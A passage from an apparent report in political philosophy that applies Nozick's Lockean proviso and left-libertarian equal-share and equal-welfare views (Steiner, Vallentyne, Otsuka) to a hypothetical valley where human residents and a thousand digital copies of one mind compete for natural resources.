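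Nozick admits that choosing the baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. His readers have mostly chosen between a world with no private property at all and one in which only the disputed thing, here the gas field, had stayed open to everyone. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that Nozick meant the first. Nozick wrote about the effects of a whole system of property, and he believed that free markets would not in practice violate the proviso, which would be hard to believe if each holding had to satisfy it separately. Vallentyne thinks the reference to a system was just a slip.

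In a world with no private property, the gas would still be under the valley and the sun would still shine on the ridge, but there would probably be no wells, chip factories or firm, or at least not for a very long time. The copy would have been free to use the gas and sunlight but would have had no way to do so. A human in that world could eat berries and drink from the stream, but software needs hardware and electricity to run. The copy's baseline is therefore worth roughly nothing, and $2 a day is more than that, so the residents owe it no compensation. They would still owe none if they raised their charge from $3 to $5 and left the copy with no money.

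Nozick's answer to the French socialist Charles Fourier supports the same conclusion. Fourier thought society owed its members a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had taken away their freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replied that society owes this only to people whom civilisation has left worse off overall. Copies never had those freedoms, and they would not exist without civilisation.

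The second baseline is more favorable to the copy. If we keep the modern economy and suppose only that the gas field had stayed open, the copy would have the same job without the $3 charge, so its claim could be as much as $3 a day. The claim would probably be smaller, because anyone with a drill could have taken gas from an open field, and the gas might have run out before Monday.

Mack, in *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), mentions other possible baselines, such as the world before, during or after the last Ice Age, or the world that would result from abolishing all property rights today. Abolishing property rights would suit the copy best, since it could then use the existing solar panels for free. Mack objects that this baseline would give people a claim on the products of other people's work. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought it no hardship to be excluded from what others have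 produced, but some hardship for a newcomer to find that others have already taken all of nature's gifts. Mill's distinction seems to favour the copy's complaint about the gas, which nobody made. The complaint still fails under Nozick's first baseline, because the copy could not have used the gas.

### When the baseline contains no such person

Without private property, the copy would not have existed, or not as the same individual. If we count non-existence as zero, any copy whose life is worth living has gained from the property system, and the owners can take nearly everything it earns without failing Nozick's test. If existence and non-existence cannot be compared, the test gives no result for the copy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. When an act or institution determines who comes into existence, it is hard to say that it made those people worse off than they would otherwise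 have been. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* credits Joachim Wündisch with recognising that this problem affects Nozick's baseline.

The residents should be careful about using this argument against the thousand, because it applies to them too. Without private property, their ancestors would have lived in other places and had different children, so the residents wouldn't exist. If owing one's existence to private property cancels the copy's claim, it also cancels the claim of a thirsty human at the only water hole in the desert. The proviso would then protect almost nobody, which Nozick cannot have intended.

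A more sensible comparison is with what somebody of the same abilities would have had. For a human, those abilities come with a body that can turn berries into energy. For a copy, the answer depends on whether we imagine it with a computer. If it has a computer and a solar panel, free sunlight would have kept it running, so whoever enclosed the ridge took something valuable from it. If it has neither, the sunlight was worthless to it. Other people made the computer, which is a reason to leave it out, but a copy without any computer has no abilities to compare. Nozick's text doesn't settle whether the comparison should include the computer.

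Gosseries uses non-existence in another way, by comparing the latecomer's position with what it would have been if the earlier person had done nothing or never lived. Steiner and Vallentyne test this on two people who live at different times and have 100 units of oil between them. The climate is cooling naturally, and both people would regard 100 units of oil as exact compensation for the colder weather. Gosseries would let the first person burn 50 units, because that person didn't cause the cooling. Steiner and Vallentyne say the first person must leave all 100, because they count the value of everything nature offers each person. If half the valley's gas had leaked away by itself before Monday, Gosseries would let the residents ignore the leak, but Steiner and Vallentyne would not.

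### Monopolies, and protection for humans

Nozick's test has more force if one owner buys the gas field, the ridge and every other source of energy within reach. Each seller may have had a good title and received a fair price, but the purchases together would violate the proviso if they left others below their baseline. Copies that own machines and panels would have the clearest complaint, because they could have used the sunlight if nobody had enclosed it. The owner could not then charge them whatever she liked. The same limit would apply if a storm destroyed every energy source but hers, although Nozick suggests the case would be different if hers survived because she had taken special precautions.

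An inventor who built the only working fusion reactor and ran it on a little seawater would not violate Nozick's proviso. Like the researcher with the drug, she would control something vital without having deprived anyone of the materials. A company that supplied all the electricity could therefore satisfy or violate the proviso, depending on how it became the only supplier.

Nozick expects monopolies of this kind to be extremely rare, because the price of a scarce resource rises as one person buys more of it. He imagines an exception in which a buyer makes simultaneous secret bids to all the separate owners. A thousand copies of one mind might be unusually good at making such bids.

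Digital persons could also become the owners. Suppose they earn far more than the residents and gradually buy the whole valley, so that the residents' children own nothing. The proviso still limits the new owners' titles, and for humans the baseline is clearly above zero, since they could have hunted, gathered and farmed on open land. The digital owners would have to leave every human at least that well off. Mack notes that separate owners can violate a proviso together even if none of them does so alone. As with pollution, it is then hard to say which owners must change their behaviour.

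Nozick explicitly excludes harm from competition, so the proviso would not protect human residents' wages or jobs against cheaper copies. But people who cannot sell their labour and have no open land to live on may well fall below their baseline. Cohen imagines Nozick replying that people whose labour nobody wants to buy would have died in the state of nature anyway. This could be true of someone too ill to gather food, but not of a healthy farmhand whose work became worthless only because a digital person does it for less.

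Still, this protection guarantees little more than a forager's standard of living. If digital persons owned 99.9% of the valley and gave each human food, shelter and basic medicine, they would probably meet Nozick's requirements.

The same baseline has an odd result for animals. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* argues that if animals have rights, it would be arbitrary to exclude them from the proviso. A deer could have lived well on unowned land, so if a data centre takes its habitat, the deer may have a stronger claim against the owners than the digital persons running in the data centre. This counts against using a wild, unowned world to measure what owners owe.

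### Cohen's objection and Schmidtz's reply

Cohen's main objection is that Nozick compares private ownership with only one alternative. Cohen imagines two people, A and B, who each grow wheat on land open to both. A then takes the land and hires B to work on it, and A's planning raises the harvest. Cohen uses letters for the quantities, and the numbers below are only examples.

| What happens to the land | A's bushels | B's bushels |
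|---|---|---|
| It stays open to both | 100 | 100 |
| A takes it and hires B | 150 | 110 |
| B takes it first and plans as well as A | 110 | 150 |
| B takes it first and plans better than A | 160 | 170 |

Nozick compares only the first two rows. B has 110 bushels instead of 100 and so cannot complain. But if B is as good a planner as A, the second and third rows differ only in who moved first. Cohen doesn't see why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if B held back out of consideration for A. Both would have been better off in the last row, yet Nozick still protects A's title. Even if only B could plan, A could take the land, give B 110 bushels to organise the work and keep the rest without contributing anything. Counting bushels also ignores how B feels about taking orders from A.

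The thousand could never have been first, so they did not lose anything described in the last two rows. But Cohen also mentions two arrangements that could include people who arrive late. One is an equal division of the land, and the other is joint ownership, under which A would need B's agreement and B could bargain for more than 110 bushels. Widerquist makes a related point about Nozick's appeal to voluntary exchange, which is that people born without property did not become propertyless by trading, because an earlier generation had already set up the system that excluded them.

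Cohen recognises that if we allow all these comparisons, every economic system fails, because somebody would have been better off under some other reasonable system. He concludes that we should stop judging economic systems in this way. Spafford, in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* (2023), keeps the proviso. He compares what would happen if everybody complied with an owner's claim with what would happen if the owner had not made it, and concludes that nobody owns any natural resources. In *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, another chapter of the book, he argues that people have egalitarian claims over how others use those resources. The thousand would do far better under that view than under Nozick's.

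Schmidtz argues in *The Institution of Property* that, contrary to what critics of appropriation think, latecomers get most of the benefit from the wealth creation that the first people to take land began. Even the poorest people today live decades longer than the English colonists who founded Jamestown in 1607. Leaving a resource unowned doesn't preserve it, either. On reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, people have caught fish by pouring bleach into the water, which also kills the coral. A fisherman who holds back only leaves the reef to the next person with bleach. Schmidtz would therefore ask those who complain that an appropriation doesn't leave enough and as good what they are comparing it to. He concludes that when a resource is scarce, the proviso can require somebody to take control of it.

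Digital persons would be extreme latecomers, and Schmidtz is surely right that they would depend on earlier people's wealth, including things like chip factories that an open commons would not have given them. His reply is less effective against Cohen. The reef example shows that somebody has to be able to keep others out, but Schmidtz himself says it is secondary whether this is an individual or a group. A trust representing everyone in the valley could have protected the gas field just as well and shared the income with newcomers. Latecomers also get the benefits he describes mainly through trade, and a copy that spends everything it earns on its machine and electricity gets very little of them beyond its own existence.

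### Mack's alternative

Mack's self-ownership proviso does not use Nozick's comparison of how well off people are. It protects a person's "world-interactive powers", Mack's term for abilities to act on things outside oneself in pursuit of one's own aims. Owning yourself is not worth much if others can leave your abilities with nothing to work on. Rodgers, in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (2021), adapts one of Mack's stories to illustrate this. Whenever Zelda is about to use something, Adam waves a magic wand that he legitimately owns and sends the thing out of her reach. He never touches her or her property, but he makes it impossible for her to do anything.

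Mack thinks Adam still owns the wand but may not use it in this way. In *Natural Rights and Natural Stuff*, he compares such cases to owning a knife, which does not entitle the owner to stab someone in the chest. Similarly, the owner of a doughnut-shaped piece of land may not refuse to let the person in the middle walk out.

In a market economy, Mack's test is whether people have roughly the range of work that a well-functioning market would offer someone with their abilities who was willing to adapt. A would-be academic who finds too many applicants for every post has to look for other work. Mack presumes that a free market meets this standard, but a person could rebut this presumption by showing that a monopoly or cartel had closed off their opportunities.

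Mack's test is much better for the copy than Nozick's because nobody has to decide what the copy would have had in the Ice Age, or whether it would have existed. If the owners of the valley cut the copy off from all electricity, they disable it at least as thoroughly as Adam disables Zelda. But the copy gets no share of the gas. If it can sell its translations and pay its bills, it has what Mack thinks others owe it, even if it has only $2 left at the end of the day.

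Humans might do worse, because if copies could do almost every job more cheaply, even a well-functioning market would offer very little to someone with ordinary human abilities, and it would be hard to show that anyone had disabled the humans. Rodgers argues that Mack cannot leave nature out so completely, because we can't tell whether people's powers have been diminished unless we know how far the natural world would have responded to them. Adding nature back would help humans, since people who can dig and hunt benefit from open land, but it would also revive the copy's problem, since software without a machine gets nothing from nature.

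*The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique of Mack and two philosophers with similar views, argues that self-ownership cannot support Mack's proviso. In *On Mack on Locke on Property*, Vallentyne makes a related objection about the power to acquire things. He says people could fully own themselves even if natural resources stayed in the commons for ever, so any right to appropriate those resources must have another basis. If these objections are correct, a copy's ownership of its mind would not be enough to show that others must leave it something to work on.

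### A decent share for everyone

A sufficiency proviso avoids the baseline problem more simply because it depends on what people need, not on what they would have had. Under Steiner and Vallentyne's version, which they call the Decent Share Proviso, you may take an unowned resource if you end up with no more than a decent share. You may take more only if you do not harm anyone left with less than a decent share.

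Suppose the valley can supply 1,100 units of energy a day, and a decent life takes 5 units for a human and half a unit for a copy. The hundred residents need 500 units and the thousand copies need another 500, so 100 units are left over for whoever took them first. If the firm starts two hundred more copies, nothing is left over. If it then starts another thousand, there isn't enough for everyone. The residents may keep their 500 units because none of them has more than a decent share, so the copies go short. Under equal division, the residents' share would instead fall with each new arrival.

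Of these provisos, this one protects humans most strongly, but it depends on someone deciding what a decent life requires. That is especially hard for digital persons, because a copy might run at a tenth of the speed on roughly a tenth of the power, and someone would have to decide how fast a decent life should go.

The minimum that Steiner and Vallentyne accept could be as low as a life worth living, which makes their objection to requiring only that minimum more pressing. If the valley could supply 11,000 units a day, the first person to take the surplus could keep 10,000 of them while everyone else had just enough. Mack would reply that a proviso is meant to protect people from dire outcomes, and that a rule against any significant inequality would be a separate theory of distributive justice. He may be right about what the word "proviso" should mean, but that doesn't explain why the first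 person should keep 10,000 units of energy that nobody created, when the firm decided how late the others would arrive.

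## Steiner's equal share for each person

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994) and several articles, Hillel Steiner argues that everyone has an equal original claim to natural resources, and that people who hold more than an equal share owe compensation to those who hold less. Arriving first would therefore not entitle anyone to keep 10,000 units of energy. To apply this rule, someone must value the resources and count the claimants, but need not decide what a decent life requires or how a copy would have lived in a world without property. The count is hard to make when firms can create new persons whenever they like.

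### Why the shares are equal

Steiner thinks rights exist to settle disputes, so they must never conflict. If you and I both had a right to the same bus seat, we could not use our rights to settle who should sit there. He therefore requires rights to be "compossible", which means that everyone can perform all the corresponding duties together.

*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996), a critical review, explains how Steiner arrives at equal shares. In one example, some people meet to distribute a bundle of apples, and nobody starts with a better claim than anybody else. Steiner sees only two options. Either each person has a title to the whole bundle, in which case their rights conflict, or each has a title to an equal part. He concludes that the shares must be equal, and he treats natural resources the same way.

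The reviewer suggests another rule, under which everyone at the meeting gets an equal share and people who arrive later get nothing. Even if everyone present approved this rule, that wouldn't show it was fair, because latecomers have no vote. But rights under this rule wouldn't conflict either, so Steiner needs a separate reason to think that arriving early gives nobody a better claim.

Steiner argues in the revised version of his 2009 article that when you appropriate a natural resource, you gain an enforceable right to keep everyone else away from it, and they lose the freedom to use it. Unless they can use something equivalent, or you compensate them, you end up with more freedom than they have. He holds that everyone has a right to equal freedom, whenever they arrive. The residents' titles to the gas field exclude the thousand digital persons as completely as they exclude anyone else.

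Comparing freedom may also avoid the problem that a copy without a machine could not have used the gas anyway. According to the review, Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something only when somebody else's action makes it impossible. On that definition, lacking a machine doesn't make a copy unfree to use the gas, but the residents' fence does. The reviewer objects that Steiner merely stipulates this definition, and that a man who accidentally locks himself in a cell seems as unfree to go to the theatre as one locked in by somebody else.

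### The global fund

Under Steiner's scheme, owners of natural resources pay the value of what they own into a global fund, and everyone in the world has a right to an equal portion. The fund pays out money because few people could use a thousandth of a gas field. *Natural Resources* points out that it is hard to see how anyone would measure equal shares of the resources themselves, whether by weight or by volume. People who favour equal shares usually mean equal shares of the benefits.

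Tideman and Vallentyne (2001), in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice*, describe how the payments could work. Each owner pays competitive rent, the rent that supply and demand would set, for natural resources in their unimproved state. Tideman would divide the money equally, so an owner who holds exactly one share gets back what they paid. Vallentyne would give more to people with poor prospects. They agree that what people owe depends only on the natural resources they claim, so a brilliant surgeon who owns no land owes nothing.

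Suppose the valley's land, gas and sunlight would rent for $2.2 million a year in their natural state, and each of the hundred residents holds an equal part. Every resident pays in $22,000 a year. The total is divided equally among 1,100 claimants, so each claimant receives $2,000 and each resident pays a net $20,000. A copy, which got nothing under Nozick's test, now receives about $5.50 a day, more than the $3 a day that the residents charge it for gas.

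This example treats the valley as the whole world. Tideman and Vallentyne argue that equal claims must cross national borders, because no country gains a special title to a resource by getting to it first. In a fund that covered eight billion people, a thousand newcomers would hardly change anyone's share, and the residents of a gas-rich valley would probably already owe money to people elsewhere. Digital persons would take a large part of the fund only if they numbered in the billions.

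### What newcomers do to the shares

Steiner and Vallentyne calculate each person's share as V/(n + m), where V is the original value of the natural resources, n is the number of people already alive, and m is the number who join them. In their example, ten people have resources worth 90 units, so each may hold 9 units without owing anyone, provided they don't use them up. When twenty more people arrive, the share falls to 90/30, or 3 units, and each of the original ten must give up 6 units or pay compensation. They can pay partly in artifacts, such as factories or improved land, if the newcomers can use them.

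If the newcomers are 2,000 digital persons instead of twenty humans, the share becomes 90/2,010, or about 0.045 units.

| Newcomers | Share for each person (units) | Left for the original ten together (units) | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90 | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 30 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.0005% |

With 2,000 newcomers, each of the original ten has to give up 99.5% of what they held. They cannot complain that the digital persons get more, because everyone gets the same share. However, the formula assumes that newcomers appear through natural forces, and a firm's decision to create them may change who has to give up resources.

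Steiner describes the payments as redress, which the review calls misleading. Suppose two people have twelve acres, and each takes only five when they could have taken six. When a third person arrives, an equal share falls to four acres, so each of the first two owes the value of one acre, although neither did anything wrong. The wording of Steiner's 2009 article suggests an answer, because it describes the duty as one not to acquire or retain more than leaves enough and as good for others. The first two breached no duty when they took five acres each, but they would breach one if they kept all five without paying the third person. This is consistent, but it means people can fall into debt just because the population has grown.

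### Individuals and generations

Gosseries's proposal to share by generation, which Steiner and Vallentyne reject, would protect the original ten humans much better. If the 2,000 digital persons formed one generation, the ten humans would keep half of the 90 units, or 4.5 units each, and each digital person would get 0.0225. Each human would have two hundred times as much as each digital person, purely because the digital person had more contemporaries. On Steiner and Vallentyne's view, no human in this case has a better claim than any digital person.

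The proposal also depends on how generations are defined. Steiner and Vallentyne define a generation as all the people who come into existence at exactly the same time. If the firm started its 2,000 digital persons one after another, each would be a generation of one. The ten humans would then share 1/2,001 of the total, about 0.045 units between them, which is a tenth of what they would get if everyone counted individually. A looser definition would help the humans, but somebody would have to choose it, and a firm could time its launches to take advantage of it.

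### A share to start with

The equal share is an initial one, so people who use it up cannot ask for more. Steiner points out that if people had a right to remain equal, anyone who ate an apple would violate it. In *Capitalism, justice and equal starts*, Steiner (1987) suggests that each person could receive a single payment on coming of age. He considers a lump sum less paternalistic than a basic income because it lets people decide when to spend the money and what risks to take with it.

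Each person's share can be initial and still shrink whenever somebody arrives, because the newcomer has an initial claim too and the people already there never had a right to more than an equal part.

The choice between a lump sum and yearly payments matters a great deal when lifespans differ widely. If rents and population stayed the same, a copy that collected $2,000 a year for a thousand years would get $2 million, while a copy that ran for one day would get about $5.50. Steiner and Vallentyne lean towards giving everyone equally valuable opportunities over a whole life, however long it lasts. The thousand-year copy would then have to live off one share, perhaps by investing it. A lump sum suits humans better than yearly payments, which would give far more to digital persons that never aged, but it would also give a copy that ran for one day as much as a human who lived for eighty years.

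### When the number of claimants has no limit

Steiner and Vallentyne assume that the number of people who will ever live is finite. If 30 people will ever live and they have 90 units of oil, each may burn 3 units. As the number of people grows without limit, the share tends to zero, and in the end nobody may burn any oil. If the number is finite but unknown, the share has a definite size that nobody can calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that we usually can't refer to particular future persons, but calculating the share requires only their number. With digital persons, that number depends on decisions that firms have not yet made.

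Steiner first defended equal shares in papers such as *The Natural Right to the Means of Production* (1977). Mack's *Distributive Justice and the Tensions of Lockeanism* (1983) explains how they treat future people. Steiner denied that living people have obligations to people who do not exist yet. But he held that everyone who comes into existence has a right to an equal share, and that each share must be small enough to leave an equal one for everyone else who will exist. People therefore could not know how much they may take without knowing how many others are still to come.

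Mack adds that, on this view, people have no duty to let future generations come into existence, but they may not force birth control on the living. A ban on starting digital persons would be easier to defend than forced birth control because it would not interfere with anyone's body, though it would still restrict what the firm could do with its own machines.

The choice-protecting theory of rights, which Steiner defends in his later work, removes the need to predict the population. If people have no rights until they exist, we can count only those alive now and recalculate when others arrive. The number of claimants is then always finite. The disadvantage is that nothing protects the resources before the others arrive.

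Suppose the original ten burn 60 of their 90 units before the twenty newcomers arrive. If future people have rights, as Steiner and Vallentyne assume for the sake of argument, the ten have used twice what they were allowed. They owe the newcomers the remaining 30 units, plus artifacts worth another 30. If future people have no rights, the ten wronged nobody by burning the 60 units, and the newcomers can claim at most the remaining 30, or 1.5 each. Residents who expected a firm to start thousands of copies would then have a good reason to burn their gas before the copies existed.

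Charging rent solves part of the problem. Tideman and Vallentyne belong to a tradition that began with the American economist Henry George, who wanted to tax the value of land. They note that people in this tradition usually treat rights over natural resources as temporary, because of the difficulties that future generations raise. Each year's rent for a sunny ridge can go to the people alive that year, and this can continue for any number of generations if nobody damages the ridge. Rent doesn't solve the problem for gas, which people can burn only once, or for a population that keeps growing, because more people share the fund each year. Tideman and Vallentyne list the treatment of future people among the questions they leave open.

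### Whether anyone has an equal claim to nature

All of this assumes that people have equal claims to natural resources, which many libertarians deny. In *Peter Vallentyne's Response to Jan Narveson*, Vallentyne argues that such claims are at least compatible with libertarian ideas about property. He imagines a woman who owns some land outright and gives it to her husband, on condition that he pay each of their two adult children a third of its rental value every year. Narveson would accept that the husband owns the land subject to this condition. Left-libertarians think every title to natural resources comes with a similar condition.

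In *Jan Narveson's Comment on Peter Vallentyne*, Narveson replies that this can't be true of every title, because the woman could impose the condition only if she had owned the land without that condition. He also denies that taking an unused thing deprives others of liberty. If two people want different things done with it, they cannot both control it, so one of them has to be disappointed, and Narveson holds that the person who got to it first decides.

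Narveson's point about the woman is not decisive. It assumes that a condition on a title must come from an earlier owner, but libertarians think people own themselves without anyone having to grant them that right. If that right needs no grantor, a condition on owning land may not need one either. The need for one person to be in control doesn't favour Narveson either, because the first-comer could keep control and pay the others.

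Vallentyne thinks his real disagreement with Narveson is over how easily people can lose their original freedom to use natural resources. Narveson thinks they lose it as soon as somebody else claims the resource, while Vallentyne thinks the claimant must also pay for any excess. Vallentyne accepts that both positions are compatible with giving everyone as much equal liberty as possible. Steiner derives equal shares from equal freedom, but if Vallentyne is right, we cannot tell from equal freedom alone whether the residents owe the thousand anything.

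Mack's objections in *Natural Rights and Natural Stuff* are harder to answer. He argues that our judgements about killing, maiming and enslaving innocent people strongly support self-ownership, and that no comparable judgements support an equal right to raw materials. If a left-libertarian appeals to a general principle of equality instead, Mack replies that the principle would also apply to bodies and talents, so some people would partly own others.

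Mack also criticises an argument from Steiner's early papers. Steiner held that an action is rightful only if the agent already has a title to every physical thing involved in it. Taking unowned land would therefore require an earlier title to it, and Steiner thought any such titles must be equal. Mack answers that if people need a title before they can acquire anything, a theory of acquisition has nothing left to explain. Steiner's later work with Vallentyne avoids this objection because it allows people to take natural resources without an earlier title.

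Finally, Mack argues that people's wealth depends much more on what they and others do with raw materials than on who first gets hold of them. This is true of most people in a modern economy, but less clearly so of a copy that earns $12 a day and spends $3 of it on the gas itself.

Vallentyne and colleagues answer the worry about bodies and talents by arguing that agents have moral standing and natural resources do not, so different principles can govern them. They also think that talented people might plausibly claim more of what everyone produces together, but that talent is a much weaker reason for taking more of what nobody produced. Someone could therefore accept equal shares of natural resources without accepting equal shares of kidneys.

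It does not show that anyone must accept equal shares of nature. Vallentyne and colleagues say they aim only to show that left-libertarianism is a coherent and distinctive view, not to defend it on moral grounds. The case for equal shares still rests mainly on the idea that nobody made the gas, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. That seems plausible for a human child born into a valley that others own. Someone who accepts the idea for the child has no obvious reason to reject it for a copy, but might become less sure of the idea itself after seeing how little 2,000 newcomers would leave for the original ten.

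### Whether the view is definite enough to use

Fried (2004), in *Left-Libertarianism*, doubts that self-ownership and equal shares give much practical guidance. She points out that ownership is a bundle of separate rights. The owner of an estate can let one person live on it, another farm it and another mine it, so knowing who owns it is not enough to know who may do what. Self-ownership has the same problem. If I want to blow smoke in your face, one of us will lose some control over our own body whether or not the law permits it.

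Fried thinks equal claims to natural resources are just as indefinite. Some left-libertarians would share only the value of land and other natural things, while others would include inherited technology, language, science and even well-functioning markets. On the broader versions, the thousand could claim part of the value of computer chips as well as gas. Fried suspects that left-libertarianism then becomes another name for ordinary liberal egalitarianism, which combines individual liberty with a fairly equal distribution of resources.

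In reply, Vallentyne and colleagues define full self-ownership as the strongest set of rights people can have over themselves that is compatible with others having the same rights over everything else. I may use my hammer, but not to smash your car, because the car is yours. Our rights don't conflict, since owning a hammer never included permission to use it however I like. Vallentyne and colleagues admit that the definition leaves open how strong people's rights to compensation should be, because stronger rights for victims mean weaker protection for those who wrong them. They also prefer a looser version, which need not forbid trivial harms and so may not settle what to do about the smoke.

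Some left-libertarians are happy to have their view described as liberal egalitarianism, but they say it starts from a different question. Rawls asks how people who cooperate should divide what they produce, whereas left-libertarians first ask who may take natural resources at all. This could make a large difference to a copy that the firm started a minute ago, because Steiner would give it a share even though it has not yet cooperated with anyone.

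Some of Fried's criticism applies less to Steiner than to others. She objects to schemes that tax people for holding natural resources and then give more of the money to people with less talent, because these schemes use one principle to collect the money and another to spend it. She accepts that left-libertarian premises imply equal division, which is what Steiner proposes. But equal division ignores need, so a human who needs ten times as much energy as a copy gets no more than the copy. *On Environmental Justice Part II* defends a less rigid version that permits some departures from equal shares to relieve disadvantage. Under that version, humans could ask for more than an equal share if they turned out to be the disadvantaged ones.

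## Otsuka's equal opportunity for welfare

Michael Otsuka would give larger shares, rather than equal ones, to people who need more to live well, such as a human with an expensive illness. He set out this view in the article *Self-ownership and equality* (1998) and developed it in a chapter of the same name (2003), which opens his book *Libertarianism without Inequality*.

### Shares that let people live equally well

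In a later summary, *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* (2006), Otsuka says that people may take unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to take an "equally advantageous" share. On his view, shares are equally advantageous if they let each person reach the same level of welfare, meaning how well that person's life goes. This standard comes from Richard Arneson's *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). Arneson later became one of Otsuka's critics.

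Mazor and Vallentyne illustrate the difference between Otsuka's view and Steiner's rule with two people who live on a single resource, manna. One has an illness, through no fault of his own, and needs two thirds of the manna to survive. The other needs only one third. Steiner's rule gives each half, so the sick man dies. Otsuka would not let the healthy one take half. He would also not consider it enough that nobody prefers someone else's share, because with half the manna each, neither person would gain by swapping, but the sick man would still die.

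The rule equalises opportunities, so people may end up unequal through their own choices. Otsuka imagines Adrian and Bruce, who have the same talents and start with equally valuable shares. Adrian works and invests for a year while Bruce lies on the beach using up what he has. Adrian ends the year richer but owes Bruce nothing, because giving Bruce half of Adrian's wealth would leave Bruce with both the money and the year at the beach.

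Nozick thought that taxing people's earnings to help others was on a par with forced labour. Otsuka replies that such a tax takes part of a person's self only in very unusual cases, such as that of a woman who weaves clothes out of her own hair. A farmer uses land as well as her own body, and she may have acquired the land on condition that she share the harvest. (A digital person has no equivalent of the hair, since everything it does uses electricity.)

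Otsuka also compares his rule to a land reform in which the government gives state-owned land to people who inherited less land than others, until everyone can live equally well. Nobody loses any inherited land. Similarly, letting less talented people take more unowned land does not take anything from the talented, whereas removing one of their kidneys would.

### Living from land without working

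Otsuka wants people to have more than a formal right of self-ownership. If one person owned all the food, he could make everyone else work for him without touching them. Otsuka therefore calls self-ownership "robust" only if a person also has enough resources that necessity never forces her to give up life, limb or labour for others.

To show that this is compatible with equal welfare, Otsuka imagines an island where most people are able-bodied and a few are too disabled to work. The disabled people get the beaches and the able-bodied get the farmland. The able-bodied want to swim, so they trade food for access to the beaches. Everyone could then live equally well without anyone having to work for anybody else.

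The arrangement fails if the able-bodied want nothing beyond what they need to survive. They can grow that on their own land, so they have no reason to trade, and the disabled could starve no matter how much beach they own. In that case, Otsuka suggests taxing only able-bodied people whom courts have rightly convicted of crimes. He thinks this is less objectionable than forcing innocent people to work for others.

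If copies could do every job more cheaply, humans in the valley would be in much the same position as the disabled islanders. Humans could own most of the gas field and the sunny ridge, and copies could work for them in exchange for energy. But for the copies' self-ownership to be robust, each copy must also own enough energy to keep itself running. The humans' income would then depend on the copies wanting more energy than that. It would be a strange accident if nobody on the island wanted to swim, but a firm could design copies that want nothing except to keep running.

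### Resources that lapse at death

If the first people on the island could leave their land to their children, anyone who came later without rich parents would find nothing to take. Since equal shares for everyone who will ever live could be vanishingly small, Otsuka lets people own resources only for life. Vallentyne and colleagues describe a version of this rule in which each generation must ensure that, when its members die, resources at least as valuable as those it acquired become unowned again. People may therefore use up some gas if they leave something of equal value behind.

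Otsuka calls this a "lifetime leasehold", and it covers improvements too. Someone who builds a solar farm on the ridge can leave her daughter neither the ridge nor the panels. For Otsuka, as for Steiner and Vallentyne, the residents' children would therefore have to claim their shares alongside the copies.

In *What Libertarians (Should) Think About Inheritance Taxation*, Twele (2022) shows how a state could enforce an egalitarian proviso when an owner dies. Suppose three people hold two units each and the rule calls for equal holdings. One dies, and one survivor takes over the estate, so he has four units and the other survivor has two. The state taxes the whole estate and divides the proceeds equally, so that each survivor has three. If a new person had arrived on the day of the death, she could have received the two units without anyone else having to give anything up.

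### Minds that need less

Nozick used the term "utility monster" for a being that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Shulman and Bostrom think the term could be offensive if such beings ever exist, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital persons could be super-beneficiaries simply because they are cheap to run, or because they live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.

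Digital minds might also feel greater pleasure than any human can. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal helps it reproduce nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom also dulls human pleasures when they go on too long. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could build minds without either limit.

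The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose 10 humans and 90 digital persons have a claim to 100 units of natural resources. A human gets one point of welfare from each unit and a digital person gets ten. If everyone has equal welfare and each human gets *h* units, each digital person needs only *h*/10. The total is then 10*h* + 90(*h*/10) = 19*h* = 100, so each human gets about 5.26 units.

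| Rule | Units for each human | Units for each digital person | Units for the 10 humans together | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1 | 1 | 10 | 910 |
| Equal welfare | 5.26 | 0.53 | 53 | 526 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0 | 1.11 | 0 | 1,000 |

Otsuka's rule is by far the best of the three for humans. They are a tenth of the population but get more than half of the resources, because digital persons need so little to live equally well. The rule that maximises total welfare gives humans nothing, since each unit does ten times as much good when it goes to a digital person. Humans might keep a little under that rule if each extra unit benefited its owner less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism would have us hand over everything and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

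"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting this. Humans might find it nearly as good as having everything, but only if digital minds had made the world astronomically rich. In the example, this split would leave each human a thousandth of a unit.

However, the digital persons have a serious complaint against equal welfare, because compared with equal division they lose ten points of welfare for every point the humans gain. One could instead send each unit wherever it brings the largest benefit, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that payments would then go to minds that are cheap to run, buying a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. Otsuka's rule does the opposite because it is based on how well whole lives can go, regardless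 of how much good the next unit would do.

Robust self-ownership limits how far the rule can equalize welfare. Suppose a digital person cannot run on less than 0.6 units. The ninety digital persons then need 54 units, which leaves 46 for the humans, or 4.6 each. Each digital person has six points of welfare and each human has 4.6, but closing the gap would leave some digital persons unable to survive on what they own. Mazor and Vallentyne note that a society could achieve full equality without violating formal self-ownership, for instance by charging advantaged people for the air they breathe. Otsuka does not go this far because he wants self-ownership to stay robust. Mazor and Vallentyne find it unclear why he relies on the robust version here when he is content with the formal one elsewhere.

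### Minds built to need more

Otsuka's rule gives larger shares to minds that get less welfare from each unit of resources. Suppose the firm builds its ninety digital persons to get only a tenth of a point of welfare from each unit, perhaps by giving them a taste for enormous simulations. Each of them now needs ten times as much as a human to live equally well. The humans' combined share of the 100 units falls from 53 to about 1.1. The number of digital persons hasn't changed, and none of them has done anything wrong.

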